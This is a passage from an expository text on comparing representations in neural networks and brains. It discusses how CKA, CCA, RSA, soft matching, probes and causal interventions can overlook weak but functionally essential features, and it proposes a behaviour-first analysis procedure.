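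*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) has much the same effect. It finds a weighted sum of one system's activity and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The weights can be as large as necessary, so a signal's size doesn't matter. All five correlations between the original and the swapped system are 1.

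The drawback is that whitening gives irrelevant activity the same variance as the features. In the example, three of the five whitened directions have no effect on the output. In the main experiment, the last hidden layer had 64 units feeding two outputs, so if all 64 directions vary, at least 62 are irrelevant. Whitening would give these 97 per cent of the variance.

The table shows the consequences for linear CKA, using all five directions of the two-feature example. In the last column, two exact copies of the system each have 95 extra directions of noise, which is not shared between them. Each noise direction has a variance of 0.01, so together they make up less than 1 per cent of the activity.

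| Treatment of each direction | Variances swapped | Hard feature missing | Exact copy, private noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.996 | 1.00 |
| Divide by √v (whitening) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Divide by √(v + 5) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Here v is the variance along the direction. Whitening ranks the swapped system above the one with a missing function, as it should, but it also lets a trace of noise make two identical systems look unrelated. The compromise in the last row keeps the noise small and largely corrects the swapped system's score. It works because the noise is much weaker than the hard feature. If some irrelevant activity had the same variance as the hard feature, 5, no rule based on variance alone could distinguish them.

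CCA can also overstate how similar two systems are. Researchers often average its correlations over only as many pairs of directions as the smaller system has. The system without the hard feature has four directions, all of which correlate perfectly with the original, so its average is 1. And if the number of units approaches the number of stimuli, CCA can find strong correlations between unrelated systems. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) left two versions of CCA out of its analysis of brain scans because the large number of voxels inflated the scores.

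SVCCA first discards the weakest components, keeping those that explain 99 per cent of the variance, and PWCCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original activity. Reintroducing variance in this way makes both versions less sensitive to noise, but it also partly restores the original bias.

Equalising variance doesn't make different codes for the same function match. For the two XOR codes, whitening only raises linear CKA from 0.2 to 0.5. CCA finds a perfect correlation for XOR itself and a correlation of zero for what the codes don't share. The perfect correlation shows that the systems share something, but a researcher would still have to identify it.

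### Does a better measure pick the right model?

Simulations can test a measure against a known answer. In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated responses from a set of 20 features, then made a rival set by replacing some of those features. A method succeeded if it scored the true set higher than the rival.

With 200 stimuli and five replaced features, the best method depended on how the response was generated. When the response was a weighted sum of features, regression was correct in 94.2 per cent of runs. RSA with correlation distance was correct in 91.6 per cent using Pearson correlation, not significantly different from regression, and in 85.3 per cent using rank correlation. When the response was an S-shaped function of the stimuli's position along the main axis of their geometry, RSA with Pearson correlation was correct in 99.0 per cent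 of runs, regression in 95.9 per cent, and RSA with Euclidean distance in only 83.4 per cent.

Whitening the candidate features made RSA less accurate for every way of generating the response. With Euclidean distance and a response that followed the main axis linearly, accuracy fell close to chance. This makes sense because variance was a good guide to importance in that case, and whitening equalizes variance.

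Gao and colleagues also tested methods that correct for noise instead of equalising the signals. The *crossnobis* distance multiplies the difference between two stimuli in one recording run by the same difference in another, so that noise independent between runs averages out. It also gives less weight to noisy directions. In simulated brain scans, it raised the accuracy of RSA from 59.8 to 66.5 per cent when neighbouring voxels shared noise, but made no significant difference when noise was independent across voxels. *Pattern component modelling* fits the predicted similarities between stimuli together with a noise term. In a comparison with regression under shared noise, it reached 98.4 per cent accuracy, while regression reached 86.5.

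These methods are useful for recordings, but they don't remove representation bias. If all directions in the two-feature example are equally noisy, weighting them by their noise leaves the variances at 50 and 5.

Adjusting a model's features to fit the brain, another common refinement, can raise its score but make it harder to tell which model is right. In one set of simulated scans, the adjustment raised the true model's correlation with the recorded similarities from 0.37 to 0.62, but it also raised the rival's from 0.33 to 0.59. At a higher noise level, it lowered the rate of correct choices from 72.8 to 67.6 per cent with shared noise and from 75.0 to 72.2 per cent with independent noise, though the drop with independent noise was within chance variation.

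In the simulations based on weighted sums, all the features that produced the response were equally strong, so the tests don't show which method would detect the loss of a weak feature that matters as much as the strong ones.

### Matching individual units

*Soft matching* restricts the comparison instead of making it more flexible. It pairs the units of one system with those of the other, and lets a unit split across several partners if the numbers differ. For units x_k in one system and y_l in the other, it chooses non-negative shares P_kl that minimise

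Σ P_kl · ‖x_k − y_l‖²,

where every unit within a system has the same total share. In the version used by Wu and colleagues, the score is the average correlation between the units of one system and their matches.

If each feature in the two-feature example has a unit to itself, soft matching solves the problem of the swapped system. The easy units match each other, as do the hard ones, and correlation ignores their size, so the score is 1. But if the five directions are spread evenly over eight units, as in the earlier example of rescaling, each unit's correlation with the same unit in the swapped system is

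(√(50·5) + √(5·50) + 45)/100 ≈ 0.77.

Its correlation with the same unit in a system without the hard feature is √0.95 ≈ 0.97, so the system missing a function again scores higher. Lampinen and colleagues raise this objection to soft matching in their 2025 perspective, because correlations between units still depend on the variance of the signals within each unit.

Wu and colleagues compared soft matching with six other measures on 35 image networks trained on the same photographs. They grouped the networks into families by architecture and training method and calculated d′, the difference between average within-family and between-family similarity, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

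| Measure | What researchers may adjust to align two systems | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | nothing | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | nothing | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | the pairing of units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | a rotation or reflection | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | weights on one system | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | weights on both systems | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | weights on both systems | 1.02 |

The measures that allow less adjustment separated the families better. On scans of four people looking at the same pictures, RSA, CKA and soft matching also distinguished visual areas better than regression did.

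This is good evidence about which measure to use for telling families apart, but different families may compute the same thing. A convolutional network and a transformer, for example, may give the same labels to the same photographs. A measure that is sensitive to every difference in variance would do well on this test, but it would also give the swapped system a low score even though its outputs are identical to the original's. The ranking in the table therefore doesn't show which measure best reflects shared computation, and it might reverse on a test of shared computation.

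Wu and colleagues also merged the similarity scores from all seven measures into one network, which raised d′ to 12.42. Part of the gain may come from the merging procedure, which repeatedly blends each model's scores with those of its nearest neighbours and so tightens existing groups. Merging can't restore a feature that all the measures underweight.

### Looking for variables by name

A researcher who already suspects that a system computes the hard feature can look for it directly. Supervised dimension-reduction methods, such as *demixed PCA*, split the activity into parts associated with task variables that the researcher specifies. In the two-feature example, averaging the activity over all inputs with the same value of the hard feature cancels the other four signals. This leaves +√5·u₂ for one value and −√5·u₂ for the other, so the only component is u₂, the direction that ordinary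 PCA ranked last.

A supervised probe does the same job, and with either method the researcher has to think of the feature first.

Supervised methods can also find features that a network doesn't use. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs without any microscope artefact, so it had no chance to learn the artefact. They then added the artefact to test images, mostly those of one type of cancer. As the correlation between artefact and cancer rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a probe's score for the artefact reached 12 per cent of the total for all the concepts they tested.

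Their method, ICON, divides a layer's variance among all the named concepts at once and assigns any shared variance to the concept that contributes most. It attributed less than 1 per cent of the variance in the last two layers to the artefact. In classifiers that had learned to rely on the artefact, it attributed as much as 43 per cent.

ICON also reports the share of variance that the named concepts leave unexplained, as a warning that the list may be incomplete. In the two-feature example, a researcher who named the easy feature and the three ignored quantities would see only 5 per cent unexplained and might stop before finding the hard feature. If the researcher named only the easy and hard features, 45 per cent would be unexplained, and the search might continue even though no feature that matters was missing.

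ICON measures a concept's importance by variance, and so does the test that Rane and colleagues used to validate it on simulated images. They defined a concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that changed when they intervened on that concept. ICON can therefore separate concepts the network uses from merely correlated ones and still rank a weak but essential feature near the bottom.

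### What the intervention experiment establishes

None of these measures tests whether activity affects the output. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with one of the networks from their main experiment. For each feature, they subtracted the average activity pattern when the feature was absent from the average when it was present. They then added multiples of this *difference vector* to the network's activity for every test input and recorded the two outputs.

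In the two-feature example, adding the hard feature's difference vector, 2√5·u₂, moves its readout from −1 to +1. If the network's answer is the sign of the readout, a push of more than half that length in the same direction flips the answer. The threshold is √5 ≈ 2.2 units for the hard feature and √50 ≈ 7.1 units for the easy one.

The trained network behaved similarly. Pushing along either feature's vector flipped that feature's label for every input without changing the other feature's labels. The exception was an extremely large push along the hard feature's vector, which also changed easy labels. As in the example, the hard feature needed a smaller push than the easy one.

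This shows that each direction is sufficient to control its output and specific to that output. It also rules out a simple defence of variance as a measure of importance, namely that the weak signal is a by-product the network ignores. However, the experiment used a single small network, and the researchers knew both features in advance.

The result of such an experiment depends on the size of the push. Suppose a researcher pushes the activity by 3 units along each of the five directions. The hard label flips for some inputs but the easy one never does, so only the hard feature seems to matter. Fixed-size pushes therefore favour features with low variance, the opposite of PCA's bias. If the researcher scales each push to the natural variation along its direction, both labels respond equally.

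Testing more directions takes time, so researchers usually select candidates first. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers tend to use PCA, regression or clustering for this. In the two-feature example, someone who tests the first four principal components finds that one controls an output and three have no effect on it. Each result is correct, but the hard feature is the fifth component, so it is never tested and the intervention doesn't reveal that the selection missed it.

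### When one cause hides another

Even a complete list of candidates may not be enough if a network has several ways to produce the same output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this problem with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock would break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so a test that removes one cause at a time would suggest that neither rock mattered.

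Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Suppose a network stores the hard feature twice, as √5·h along u₂ and again along another direction u₆, and outputs the sign of the sum of the two projections. Setting either projection to zero leaves the sign unchanged for every input, so removing one at a time shows no effect. Setting both to zero reduces the hard output to chance accuracy.

The problem is milder if the researcher measures the sum itself, because removing one direction halves the sum. Mueller concedes that causes in neural networks often add up this way, which makes each of them detectable. Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model.

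*Preemption* is better documented. Here one cause acts and prevents a backup from having any effect, as when Suzy's rock arrives first. In language models, some attention heads take over when researchers disable others. Mueller expects removing one component at a time to reveal the active component but miss the backup. This assumes that the backup compensates only partly. If it compensated fully, the output wouldn't change and the researcher would miss both.

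Lampinen and colleagues cite Mueller for the related danger that a strong intervention can overwhelm the effects of other causes. In the network that stores the hard feature twice, the two projections add up to about 4.5 when h = +1. Subtracting 10 along u₂ makes the sum negative and flips the answer for every such input, so a researcher might conclude that u₂ is the only mechanism. Subtracting the natural difference of 2√5 instead makes the two projections cancel exactly, and the network has no clear answer. The failure to flip the answer would show that something else contributes.

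Mueller recommends adding activity where a component is silent as well as removing it where it is active. In the example, adding enough activity along either u₂ or u₆ flips the answer, so this test would find both directions, whereas single removals find neither. Testing combinations would also work, but 64 units have about 18 billion billion possible subsets, so Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time. Mueller also suggests using more varied inputs. If a network responds to geographical and political terms with separate components, a narrow set of questions about countries may activate both every time.

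Causal experiments can also miss the steps by which a network computes a hard feature. Many studies keep a component only if changing it alters the model's final prediction. One such study of Pythia-70M, a small language model, found a feature for continuing numbered lists but no earlier components that produced it. Mueller instead measured effects on this feature's own activity and found a chain from detectors for particular numbers to detectors for sequences of numbers, and then to detectors for increasing sequences. Testing for local effects in this way brings in many more components, including some that merely reflect the chosen texts, such as a group of features in this case that responded to a citation format.

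### Putting brain activity into a model

Intervening on a living brain is much harder than intervening on a network. In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) intervened on the network instead. They fitted a linear map from recorded brain activity to one layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, and replaced that layer's activity with the translated brain activity for new images. If the brain area and the layer correspond, the rest of the network should classify the object without receiving the image as input.

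This test can detect failures that a regression score hides. Suppose the brain area has everything in the two-feature example except the hard feature. Its activity still predicts 95 per cent of the variance in a model with both features. When the translated activity replaces the model's own activity, the model still gets the easy output right, but its hard output is no better than guessing.

Earlier studies based on shared variance had matched early visual areas with early layers of a network and late areas with late layers. Sexton and Love found that all areas, even V1, worked best when connected to late layers. This held for two sets of human brain scans, and recordings from neurons in macaques gave a similar result for V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Sexton and Love concluded that the whole visual pathway carries information about object categories, although most of the activity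 in early areas follows simpler properties of the image.

One proposal is that late areas send this information back. In the macaque recordings, overall firing in V4 initially predicted later firing in IT. For the activity that could drive the network's decision, IT initially predicted later activity in V4. This fits the proposal, but predicting one signal from another's past can't rule out a third area that influences both.

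They also checked whether the method favours late layers. When they replaced brain activity with the images' pixels, the earliest layers worked best. Noise they added to one layer also shrank as it passed through later ones. But brain scans contain far less detail than pixels, so the early layers may have needed more information than the scans provided.

The experiment shows that the model can use information from V1. Its main limit is that it can't show whether the animal's brain uses that information, because the researchers reanalysed existing recordings and did not manipulate a brain. The test also covers only functions that the model has. If the brain computes the hard feature but the model has an output only for the easy one, the connected system performs perfectly and the hard feature remains undiscovered.

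### Starting from behaviour

Lampinen and colleagues propose starting from a complete description of what the system does, then checking whether the features found so far account for all of it. The two-feature network shows how this could work:

1. *List the outputs.* The network gives two answers for every input.
2. *Find candidate features.* PCA puts the easy feature first, and an intervention confirms that it controls one of the answers.
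3. *Keep only what the candidates explain.* Replace the activity with √50·e·u₁ and run the readout. The easy answer is always right, but the hard one is right only half the time.
4. *Use the unexplained answer as a label.* Average the original activity over inputs where the network answers +1 for the hard feature, and subtract the average where it answers −1. The result is 2√5·u₂.
5. *Intervene and repeat.* A push along u₂ flips the hard answer. With both features in place, the readout gives the original answers for every input.

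At this point, 45 per cent of the variance is still unexplained, but the researcher can stop because removing it changes neither answer. A target of explaining 95 per cent of the variance would have required the researcher to account for irrelevant activity, and PCA can meet that target without capturing the hard feature.

The procedure also removes much of the need to guess features in advance, because the network's own answers serve as the labels. It works best near the output. Averaging by the hard answer shows where the last layer represents that answer, but it may find nothing in an earlier layer that holds W, X, Y and Z separately, because each bit on its own is unrelated to whether their sum is odd.

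A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of only ten pieces, so researchers have to test a sample, in which rare behaviour is easy to miss. If a feature changes the answer for one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs will contain no such case about 90 per cent of the time. Tests on ordinary inputs can also miss failures on unfamiliar ones. For example, the simplified transformers of Friedman and colleagues matched the originals on familiar bracket structures but failed on new ones. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend testing behaviour in many settings, with deliberate changes that may engage different mechanisms.

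Researchers can't yet carry out even step 3 in a brain. They record only some of an area's neurons, and they can't replace all of its activity with the part that their features explain and then watch what the animal does. An experiment also samples only a small part of the animal's behaviour, so activity that seems irrelevant to the laboratory task may control behaviour that nobody measured.
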